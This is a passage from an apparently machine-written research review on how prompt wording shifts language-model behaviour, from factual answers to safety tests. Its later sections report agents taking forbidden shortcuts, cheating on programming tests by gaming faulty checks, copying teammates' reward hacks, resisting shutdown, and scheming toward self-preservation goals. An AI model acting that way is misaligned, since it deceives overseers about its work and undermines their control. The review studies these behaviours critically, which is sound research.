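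Some settled answers reversed completely. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate ten times out of ten. When the conversation already contained ten judgements, mostly "no", it judged the same comment appropriate all ten times. The rejected comments came from a set that included threats and hate speech, and a rude remark may look mild beside those. If so, the earlier judgements suggested a standard for "appropriate" that the question hadn't defined, which is closer to supplying missing information than to a nudge.

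### When the model is sure of its knowledge

All of Temkit's questions call for judgement. Among factual questions, too, models hold on to some answers much more firmly than others. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,608 short factual questions to 14 models, first alone and then with a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X". They graded each question by how many of three other models could answer it. When the user's opinion was wrong, the 14 models gave up a correct answer this often:

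| Difficulty of the question | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| None of the three other models was right | 43.8% |
| One was right | 35.0% |
| Two were right | 24.7% |
| All three were right | 12.2% |

Every question has one right answer, so the kind of task can't explain a difference of more than three to one. How hard a question is for other models is only an indirect sign of a model's own uncertainty, but a model is more likely to be unsure of a correct answer when all three other models got the question wrong.

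Even on the easiest questions, accuracy fell to 57% when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", far below its level with any other phrasing. Seo and colleagues suggest that this wording may have changed the task. The question literally asks what "we" think, and the user has just said that we think X, so a model that repeats X may be answering that question rather than changing its answer to the factual one.

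The subject of the question also mattered. Among the easiest questions, models gave up 13% to 16% of their correct answers about people, the arts and sport, but only 9% to 11% about geography, history, science and culture. Seo and colleagues think models are less certain of facts about particular people and events, which would make this another effect of uncertainty that the difficulty grades were too coarse to detect.

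The same explanation is harder to apply to the question "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", where a wrong opinion from the user overturned 84% of the correct answers. Seo and colleagues noticed that in questions of this type, the "wrong" opinion sometimes named a broader or narrower category than the marked answer, such as reptile or viper instead of snake. A water moccasin is all three, so a model can be quite sure what the animal is and still accept the user's answer, even though the dataset counts only one answer as correct. Here the number of acceptable answers may matter separately from the model's confidence.

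In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked confidence to stability when the prompt contained no suggested answer. They gave three small models of the time everyday multiple-choice questions under 12 prompt templates. They measured sensitivity as the average difference in correctness between pairs of templates, so a question with one wrong result out of 12 scores 0.17. The models gave the highest probability to their chosen option on the questions where the template made the least difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the confidence figure is averaged over the same 12 templates, not measured separately beforehand.

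A model can be consistently wrong on a hard question rather than uncertain, and rewording the prompt then has little effect. On programming problems that were difficult for it, Llama 3 70B tended to fail under every prompt template, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some and failed under others. GPT-4o had higher average accuracy (79.8% against 70.8%) but was about twice as sensitive to the template.

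Zhuo and colleagues also found that the effect of rewording varied widely among open-ended requests. They had two versions of GPT-4 reword 500 difficult requests and used an LLM judge to score the replies. Rewording changed the quality of replies least for tasks such as business solutions and IT problems, and most for tasks such as data visualisation and scripting. They attribute this to the first group drawing on established knowledge and the second requiring long, partly creative outputs. The ranking doesn't follow open-endedness, since people can test a script by running it but can't test business advice that way.

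Confidence is only a guess at the cause here, because it wasn't measured for these requests. The judging may also have been noisy. Rewording a request changed a typical model's score by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly as much as the 0.275 difference between Llama 3 8B and the much larger 70B. It seems unlikely that rewording matters almost as much as such a large difference in model size.

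### Advice and the step between yes and no

Framing can change a model's advice considerably without reversing it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about 240 decisions, such as whether to start a treatment or put savings into a friend's company. One version of each prompt gave the chance of a good outcome, for example 60%, and another gave the chance that it would not happen, 40%. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

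Switching between the two versions changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but turned "yes" into "no" or the reverse in only 0.63%. Of the 2,153 changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", so the framing mostly affected whether the model gave a definite answer. In the most common change, with 1,301 cases, the model answered "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. In another 681 cases, the answer went from "yes" to "uncertain".

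A modest push would have this effect if "uncertain" lies between "yes" and "no". A small push can move a model into or out of "uncertain" when it is already near the boundary, but moving it from "yes" to "no" takes a push large enough to cross the whole "uncertain" range. A study that offered only "yes" and "no" could have found a very different rate of reversal, because every undecided model would have had to give one of those two answers.

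A model can recommend "uncertain" every time, so that recommendation doesn't mean its answers vary. To measure chance variation, Zhang and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts three times on three models. Pairs of answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for pairs with different wordings. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

These repeats don't rule out an important role for uncertainty, however, because the models ran at temperature zero. At that setting, a model that favours "uncertain" over "no" by 51% to 49% will give the same answer nearly every time, even though a slight change in wording could reverse it. The low rate of disagreement is therefore consistent with either a strong preference for one answer or a near tie. Repeating the prompts at an ordinary temperature would distinguish the two.

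Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when one wording was repeated, even though the second probability can be calculated from the first. Instructing the model to calculate both probabilities and ignore how the prompt expressed them cut the rate only to 22.8%.

A model can be sure of its answer even when the outcome of the decision is uncertain. The framing changed the models' risk ratings most when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points out of five at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 points at 80%. If even odds made models easy to sway, the effect should have been largest near a 50% chance.

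The difference also complicates *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), in which nine models weighed a clue of their own against the opinions of other experts. The models gave too much weight to the others' opinions only in a legal task, where each piece of evidence was right 55% of the time. In a medical and an investment task, where the evidence was right 67% and 70% of the time, they gave every source too little weight. The models seemed to conform when the evidence was uncertain, but their own answers varied little. When the evidence made one verdict only 55% likely, they still chose it about 94% of the time. The tasks also differed in subject, so something about legal cases, rather than the weaker evidence, could have produced the result.

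### Surgical decisions that were already settled

In the simulated hospital department of Bai and colleagues, the autocratic persona had its largest effect on borderline cases, but the avoidant persona did not. A third persona, a consultative chair who asks junior colleagues for their views, also affected borderline cases most. It halved their rate of immediate surgery, from 56% to 28%, and changed the rate in the other cases by only about five percentage points. But when the prompt described only the consultative chair's personality, the rate fell most in the clear cases. With these mixed results and only six to eight cases in each group, it is hard to say that personas mattered most in the borderline cases.

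The chair's choices without a persona are a better guide than these groups to which decisions were settled, and the cases can be regrouped that way using the published counts. The figures are the number of runs in which the chair chose to operate immediately.

| Without a persona, the chair operated immediately | No persona | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all three runs (7 cases) | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
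| In one or two runs (10 cases) | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| In no run (3 cases) | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The autocratic persona settled every undecided case in favour of immediate surgery and also produced that choice in more than half of the runs on cases where the chair had never made it. The avoidant persona reversed the decision in 20 of 21 runs on cases where the chair had always chosen immediate surgery. In percentage points, the choices shifted at least as much in these previously consistent cases as in the undecided ones.

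Three runs are a weak test of whether a decision is settled, because a chair with an 80% chance of operating immediately would do so in all three about half the time. Still, the prompts were probably strong enough to overturn even a firm decision. The avoidant chair's prompt, for instance, was close to an order to prefer treatment without an operation.

The starting point still mattered under both personas. The autocratic chair hesitated only over the three cases where the chair without a persona had never operated immediately. The avoidant chair operated immediately only once, on a case where the chair without a persona had always done so. The personas seem to have shifted the threshold for surgery while largely keeping the cases in the same order, as would happen if each persona pushed every case by about the same amount.

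### When the prompt leaves something out

Researchers can also make a model unsure without changing the task, by leaving information out of the prompt. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions for the same questions. The minimal prompts gave little beyond the question and its options, while the full instructions also stated the task and the allowed answers. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the full instructions.

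The questions and their right answers were the same throughout, so the kind of task can't explain this difference. Average accuracy rose by only about 3%, which suggests that the minimal prompts left the models more unsure of what to do than of the answer. When Pecher and colleagues let models reply freely to minimal prompts, the models often continued the text. For instance, a model asked to classify a film review might write more of the review. Adding two worked examples of each answer reduced sensitivity most consistently, even when the prompt was otherwise minimal.

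The tenfold difference probably overstates the effect of a clear instruction. Pecher and colleagues obtained these figures by comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers, which were often tiny under minimal prompts, so some of the spread likely comes from the scoring method. GPT-4o also wrote some of the full instructions using others as examples, and ten similar prompts will produce similar scores. Full instructions did worse than minimal prompts for every model on AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, and they sometimes increased the spread. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and many had not been trained to follow instructions.

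The multiple-choice sets left out information about the form of the task. When a prompt leaves out details of the answer itself, models often still answer consistently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports tests of three coding models on programming tasks whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Inconsistency was measured as the chance that two programs written for the same task would give different results on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency was 2.79 times as high with the faulty descriptions as with the originals.

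The average includes many tasks with no inconsistency. In the altered versions of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of fault. The same thing happened with a problem in the original set that asks for the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words, without saying how to compare them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, although the tests expected the largest whole number.

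A model can answer an underdetermined task consistently, and that consistent answer is often wrong. For between 23% and 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten generated programs agreed with each other and failed the tests, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. *Why Don't You Know?* similarly reports that estimates of uncertainty fell when a question was vague.

Ten samples can miss a second reading. If a model chose another reading 10% of the time, ten samples would miss it about 35% of the time. With 25 samples, the share of altered tasks that still showed only one reading fell to between 24% and 62%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 samples to be 95% confident that any unseen readings have a combined probability below 1%. Many of these tasks therefore have a dominant reading and rarer alternatives, which a strong enough push might bring out.

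Richter and Papadakis repeated each description without rewording it, so their results show that a model can answer an underdetermined task consistently, but not how easily a change in the prompt would change its answer. Tasks on which hundreds of samples agree would be good for testing whether a mild rewording can still lead the model to write a program that follows a different reading of the description.

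### What uncertainty doesn't explain

None of these studies compares factual and open-ended tasks on which a model's answers are equally varied, so they can't show how much of the difference between the tasks comes from uncertainty. Uncertainty probably accounts for a large share when the influence is weak, such as a user's mild opinion or a run of unrelated judgements. In the study by Seo and colleagues, answers about the hardest facts changed more than three times as often as answers about the easiest, and Temkit's most uncertain judgements moved about three times as far as the settled ones. Each difference appeared within one broad kind of task.

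The clearest gap is in explaining how much a prompt shifts an answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with hints from a friend or a dog, some exam questions were much easier to influence than others, and the model's starting probability did not account for the difference. Opinions and creative requests may be easier to influence, but this is still unknown.

Uncertainty doesn't easily explain the effect of roles on rule-following either. Without a role, the models that Ji and colleagues tested followed rules such as word limits about as reliably as many models answer exam questions, but adding a role lowered rule-following far more than it usually lowers exam accuracy. Rule-following might vary more from run to run than exam answers do, but averages can't show whether it does. If it doesn't, the difference must come from what the role requires.

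We also can't use the model's uncertainty to predict the direction of a change. In tests by Hu and colleagues, expert personas raised scores for extracting facts from a text but lowered them for coding. To explain that difference, we would need to know what the personas make the model more likely to do.

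## How much do prompts change safety-relevant behaviour?

The effect of prompt wording on safety-relevant behaviour ranges from as small as its effect on factual answers to as large as its effect on open-ended ones. In one experiment, adding short phrases changed how often models complied with harmful requests by up to about 40% relative to the starting rate, which may be only a few percentage points. AI agents (models that use tools and take several steps towards a goal) often keep to a clear rule when the prompt stresses how much is at stake. But their behaviour can change almost completely when a prompt changes what they are allowed to do or tells them how to handle a conflict between two goals. Some models almost never misbehave under one prompt but often do under another.

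### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse clearly harmful requests, so refusals might be about as stable as answers about well-known facts. A 2025 experiment tested both by putting nine short phrases in front of otherwise unchanged prompts, using six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The phrases included flattery, threats, urgency, a call to stay calm and a request for expert rigour. The prompts were hard science questions (GPQA Diamond), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), Python tasks (MBPP+) and 440 harmful requests (SORRY-Bench). The table shows the range of median changes across the nine phrases, relative to the score with no phrase.

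| Measure | Lowest change | Highest change |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond score | −6.8% | −1.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | −12.0% | +2.4% |
| MBPP+ score | −1.5% | +3.6% |
| Harmful requests complied with, OpenAI models | −40.7% | −27.6% |
| Harmful requests complied with, Llama models | −34.4% | +18.5% |
| Harmful requests complied with, Qwen models | −36.3% | +40.5% |

The published tables give only relative changes, so the effect in percentage points is unclear. Harmful requests look much easier to steer than science questions here, but the starting rates may be low. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, a 40% relative rise takes it to 14%, a gain of four percentage points. Counted as refusals, the same change is a fall from 90% to 86%, or 4.4% in relative terms. A model that scores 50% on GPQA and loses 6.8% of its score drops by 3.4 points, which is nearly as much. If the first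 model had complied with 40% of harmful requests to begin with, the same relative rise would be 16 points.

The drops in GPQA score could be due to chance. Each phrase had a single run, with a standard error of about 9% of the score, larger than any of the changes. The score fell with all nine phrases, but they share one baseline, and if that baseline score was slightly high by chance, every phrase would look harmful.

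The results for harmful requests are better supported because each phrase had 16 runs. The request for expert rigour was the only phrase that reliably raised average compliance across the models. Compliance rose by 40.5% in the Qwen models and 18.5% in the Llama models, but fell by 30.0% in the OpenAI models. Expert roles can also strengthen refusals, as the safety monitor persona did in some of the models Hu and colleagues tested.

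In the OpenAI models, all nine phrases lowered compliance by similar amounts, although flattery and threats have little in common. Perhaps any unusual sentence in front of a harmful request makes these models more likely to refuse it.

### Clear and borderline requests

An average compliance rate covers both requests that a model almost always refuses and borderline ones that it answers about half the time. Even if a phrase pushes the model equally hard on every request, most of the change in the average can come from the borderline ones.

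Suppose a test has 90 requests that a model complies with 1% of the time and 10 that it complies with 50% of the time. On average, it complies with 5.9 requests. A phrase that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of complying raises the rates to 1.6% and 62%, and the average to 7.7 requests. This is a 30% increase, and about two thirds of it comes from the ten borderline requests.

Refusals of clearly harmful requests would then be nearly as stable as answers about well-known facts, while responses to borderline requests would vary more, as opinions do. The nine-phrase experiment may fit this pattern, but its averages don't separate the two kinds of request.

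### Sensitive topics and agreeing with users

Questions about justice, drugs or gun control are usually harmless, but models tend to answer them cautiously. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, concludes that a user's tone affects GPT-4's answers to everyday questions but hardly matters on sensitive topics. Bardol wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions. GPT-4 answered each version once, then rated whether its own answer took a positive, neutral or negative position. The results for sensitive topics were:

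| Version of the question | Negative answers | Neutral answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Neutral | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Positive | 0% | 60% | 40% |

These figures seem to contradict the conclusion. The share of negative answers fell from 67% for negative versions of the questions to 0% for positive ones. Across all 52 questions, the drop was smaller, from 11.5% to 1.9%. GPT-4 nearly always gave neutral answers to neutral questions, but often did not when the question was leading.

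The two sets of figures also conflict. A share of 8% requires at least 12 questions, so 67% means at least eight negative answers. Yet 11.5% of 52 is only six, and that total should include those eight. We therefore can't tell from the study whether tone matters less on sensitive topics. Some individual answers did stay consistent, such as GPT-4's answer that AI can't fully replace teachers.

The versions also differed in more than tone. One reads "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration", which states an opinion, so the study partly tests whether GPT-4's answers agree with the user. Bardol calls a positive answer to a negative question an "emotional rebound", but the answer may simply contradict the user's opinion.

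Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, added sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Factual accuracy changed by about 2% at most. To measure agreeableness, they asked the model which was more positive, the reply to the prompt with the emotional sentence or the reply to the prompt without it. A score of 0.5 means neither kind of reply won more often. Scores ranged from 0.22 for insecurity to 0.73 for encouragement.

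The comparison exaggerates this effect, which looks much larger than the one on accuracy. The emotional version would score 1.0 even if it made every reply only very slightly warmer, because it would win each time. A warmer reply also doesn't necessarily agree with the user more. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the emotional sentences and also produced and judged the replies, so its own tendencies may have affected the result.

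Models also give in to a user's wrong opinion more often on hard factual questions than on easy ones.

### Agents with a tempting shortcut

An agent that can change files or spend money may have to choose between finishing its task and following a rule. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Across 1,680 runs, the models took the shortcut 86 times (5.1%).

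Each task had eight versions. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%). The table shows how the rate differed in other versions.

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Calling success critical | 0.0 |
| Also adding existential stakes | −0.5 |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
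| Blocking the approved procedure | +15.7 |

The first two changes affect framing and had almost no effect on behaviour. The last three change the rules or the available options, so they are closer to adding information, and an agent that takes a permitted shortcut isn't misbehaving. The experiment could have missed a small effect of framing, because even doubling the baseline rate would add only four shortcuts in 210 runs.

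The models also differed greatly. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

Whether models follow a rule can depend much more on wording. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. A state regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much and took longer to deliver. One version of the prompt said that purchases over $1,000 now required a certified supplier. Another added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. A third said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. Each model answered each version up to 25 times. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

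| Model | Command (%) | Command with a small fine (%) | Information only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Five of these models have the same perfect score in the first column, but the second and third columns show that some were much closer to breaking the rule than others. Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the fine to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

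The third version also weakens the rule. A regulation that "covers" a purchase doesn't clearly require anyone to buy from a certified supplier, so choosing the cheap toner may follow from a reasonable reading of the prompt.

A deadline had the largest effect. When the prompt gave the regulation as information, mentioned a small fine and said the order was urgent, all 12 models chose certified suppliers at most 9% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B fell to 9% and Qwen 3.5 Flash to 0%, although both had followed the rule at least 84% of the time without the deadline. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that urgency is a weakness every model shares, but the urgent order also gave the models a practical reason to avoid certified suppliers, which needed seven or eight days to deliver while the others needed two or three. This may be why the deadline mattered so much here, even though calling a task critical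 made no difference in the office tasks.

### When the prompt settles a conflict

Some agents misbehave because their instructions conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created programming tasks with such conflicts by changing the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written description. A program that matches the description fails at least one test, so any program that passes them all must have cheated, for example by recognising a particular test and returning the answer needed to pass it.

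One study compared four prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the description and pass every test. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On one set of altered tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the prompt that led to the most cheating and 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%.

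The four prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks. We would expect this contrast if behaviour were easier to steer than ability. But the original tasks had no deliberate contradictions, so an instruction about flawed tests couldn't have done much there.

The strict instruction was less effective on larger software projects, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate under the strict prompt from 54% to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These models probably differ in more than their understanding of the instructions.

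Prompt wording has a similar effect in shutdown tests. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro treated finishing the task as the main goal in its reasoning. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini. The original instructions didn't specify which goal came first, so the result gives little reason to attribute the resistance to self-preservation, though the same mistake would still be a problem in a real agent.

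### Wording written to provoke

Other prompts are designed to make models misbehave. The resulting rates of misbehaviour show what a model can do under pressure, but we shouldn't treat them as estimates of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that its users don't share. They compared agents given an ordinary task with agents that also had a long-term goal, such as ensuring their own continued use. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of runs counted as scheming without the goal, and 74% to 81% with it. Threatening consequences for failure, without giving a long-term goal, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

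Even the lower range is probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the test included only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed after receiving both a long-term goal and a hint. The LLM judge may also have inflated the rates. When Ruan and colleagues compared it with human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and it missed no scheming. This is possible only if it labelled every run in the comparison as scheming. It did label many runs as honest in the main experiment, but the comparison doesn't show whether those labels were correct.

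Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ended prompts with one of two opposite instructions, using 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown or copying itself. One instruction encouraged the model to preserve its ability to finish the task, while the other forbade deception and resistance to shutdown. Qwen3-30B endorsed the unwanted behaviour in 81.7% of its replies with the first instruction and 2.8% with the second. There was no neutral version, so we can't tell how much the first instruction raised the rate and how much the second lowered it.

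Before instruction tuning, the same model's rates were 60.0% and 25.4%. In log-odds, the gap between the two endings was about 1.5 before tuning and 5.0 after. This supports the idea that instruction tuning makes some behaviour easier to steer. However, the endings were instructions, and a tuned model should follow instructions more closely. The model also only described what it would do, and an agent with real tools might act differently.

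### How a rare behaviour became common

An agent that rarely cheats may still cheat readily in a different context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

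Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that difference could come from the tasks, because agents were more likely to see a cheat on a problem where cheating was easy. Later experiments avoided this by placing a real cheat in the record. The table shows how often agents cheated.

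| Model | No cheat in the record (%) | One accepted cheat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 |

The first model's 44% is far above its 7% when working alone. Vaid attributes this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 did, but those agents were working in teams, so the comparison changes two things at once. Still, it is striking that an ordinary sentence that doesn't mention cheating might make so much difference.

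A teammate's cheat shows an agent a working method and suggests that cheating is acceptable. The method alone had a smaller effect in one experiment, where anonymous cheating code raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most of the effect remained without the approval.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing the cheat may have had no effect on it, or it may have been so unlikely to cheat beforehand that the same influence was too weak to make it cheat. For GPT-4.1, the accepted cheat raised the log-odds of cheating by about 4.1. An increase of that size would take a 1% chance to about 39%, but a 0.01% chance only to about 0.6%, and cheating at that rate would probably not appear in 84 runs. Both starting rates would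 look like zero in a small test. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than GPT-5.5 in other coding tests.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. In one experiment with unlabelled code, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Some agents also cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 70% among those who had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those who had started with an empty record.

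Agents' tendency to follow a group can survive changes in wording. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, introduced a group's opinions to agents in five different ways. On all three models tested, an agent became more likely to adopt an opinion as more of the group held it, and the relationship kept the same S-shape. But the wording did change how strongly the group influenced the agent and how large a majority it took to tip it, so a group near the tipping point could end up with a different opinion because of the prompt.

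### Rewording the tests themselves

In most of the agent experiments, the added text changed the rules, the goal or what the agent knew. Rewordings that keep the meaning have produced less consistent results. A 2026 project reworded prompts from three alignment evaluations, tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They covered honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations, from spelling mistakes to changes of sentiment, and 14 models answered them.

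Larger models were not clearly steadier, and deeper changes did not clearly have larger effects, though the team had expected both. A variation that made one model look worse often had a different effect on another model or evaluation. The main exception was presenting a question as hypothetical, which consistently increased sycophancy. This framing had less effect on more capable models, but that trend came largely from a few weak Llama models.

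The test was too small to show that wording has no consistent effect. Each evaluation had only two or three original prompts, and each model answered each variation four times. On the honesty and persuasion tests, which scored each reply as pass or fail, one changed reply moves a variation's result by 25 percentage points. Many scores also started close to the top or bottom of the scale, so they could move in only one direction.

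On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed scores more than repeating the original did for nearly all the models. The evidence was weaker for the other two tests. Wording probably affects these evaluations, but differently for each combination of model and prompt, so an average across models can hide the effect.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) found larger changes in a small trial of agents with no assigned task. With the original prompt, one model probed the boundaries of its environment in about 3 turns per run. With two rewordings that kept the same meaning, it almost never did (0.0 to 0.1 turns). A second model, from the Llama family, probed more often after rewording, in 0.6 to 1.0 turns per run instead of 0.13. Without an assigned task, many courses of action were acceptable, and small differences in wording may have decided which one the agents took. Each wording was tested in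 only ten runs, but the first model's change is too large to dismiss easily.

### Cheap control and fragile scores

If behaviour is easy to steer, developers can improve it quickly without retraining the model. One clear instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the simpler programming tasks, and another ended resistance to shutdown in three models. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the tasks with a blocked procedure on two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 to 4 in 18 runs. Offering an approved way to report the problem worked equally well.

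The same results make a good score harder to trust. Someone who tested GPT-5 only with the strictest programming prompt would see a cheating rate of 1% and could reasonably think the problem was solved, while a customer who used a looser prompt might see a rate near 90%. Hoscilowicz describes a related dilemma for open-weight models, which developers want to be easy to control but hard for attackers to misuse. These goals conflict because a model that follows a short instruction to behave well may also follow one that provokes bad behaviour.

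A safety instruction is most useful if it still works when someone else adds to the prompt. Okamoto and colleagues tested an instruction that told their purchasing agents to obey all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Across nine kinds of pressure from users, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points but GLM's by only 7. In the test with an urgent order and a small fine, it brought Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance back to 100%, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Gemma stayed at 0%.

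## How should the effect of a prompt intervention be measured?

Suppose that changing the tone of a prompt raises scores by 0.2 percentage points on factual questions and by 15 on open-ended ones. A test suite in which 90% of the questions are factual would report this average effect:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.68 points

The average change of 1.7 points isn't close to the change on either kind of question. With equal numbers of each, the same results would average 7.6 points, so the average depends mostly on the share of open-ended questions in the suite. Researchers should report the two kinds of task separately and test whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. They also need a scale that suits both kinds of score, enough data, and a grader that doesn't score a change in style as a change in quality.

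### Testing the gap directly

If an effect is statistically significant on open-ended tasks but not on factual ones, it is tempting to conclude that the prompt affects open-ended tasks more. This doesn't follow. A statistics blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives the example of one experiment with an effect of 25 and another with an effect of 10. Both have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 10. The first effect is significant and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 15, and its standard error is:

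√(10² + 10²) = 14.1

The difference is barely one standard error from zero, so chance could easily explain it. Researchers often fail to test such differences, even in fields with a much longer history of experiments. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers studying whether a treatment affected males and females differently tested the interaction between sex and treatment only 29% of the time.

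The direct test is simple if every question appears both with and without the intervention:

1. For each question, subtract the average score without the intervention from the average score with it.
2. Average these differences separately for open-ended and factual questions.
3. Subtract the factual average from the open-ended one. The result is the interaction.
4. Divide the interaction by its standard error. A result beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

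standard error = √( s²ₒ / nₒ + s²_f / n_f )

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences from step 1, n is the number of questions, and the subscripts stand for open-ended and factual. In the opening example, the interaction is 14.8 points. With 100 questions of each kind and standard deviations of 40 and 15 points, its standard error would be 4.3 points, so the interaction would be clearly significant.

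More complicated designs need a mixed-effects model, which estimates the prompt's effect while allowing for each question's difficulty. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that with two conditions such a model gives the same answer as comparing paired scores, and extends it to any number of conditions. The model should also let the prompt's effect vary between questions. Otherwise a few very responsive questions will count as evidence about the whole category, and the error estimates will be too small.

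Detecting an interaction often takes far more data than detecting an average effect. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect in a balanced experiment. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as much data. In that case, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average. Prompt research may not need the extra data, because if an intervention doesn't change factual answers, the interaction is twice as large as the average effect and equally easy to detect.

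### Points, odds and remaining room

A rise of 3 points in accuracy and a rise of 0.3 on a five-point rating are not comparable as raw numbers. Even two percentages can be hard to compare, as when an intervention raises accuracy on a factual task from 95% to 98% and the share of replies that favour remote work from 50% to 60%.

| Measure | Factual task | Opinion task | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
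| Percentage points | 3 | 10 | Opinion |
| Cohen's d | 0.14 | 0.20 | Opinion |
| Log-odds | 0.95 | 0.41 | Factual |
| Share of remaining room | 60% | 20% | Factual |

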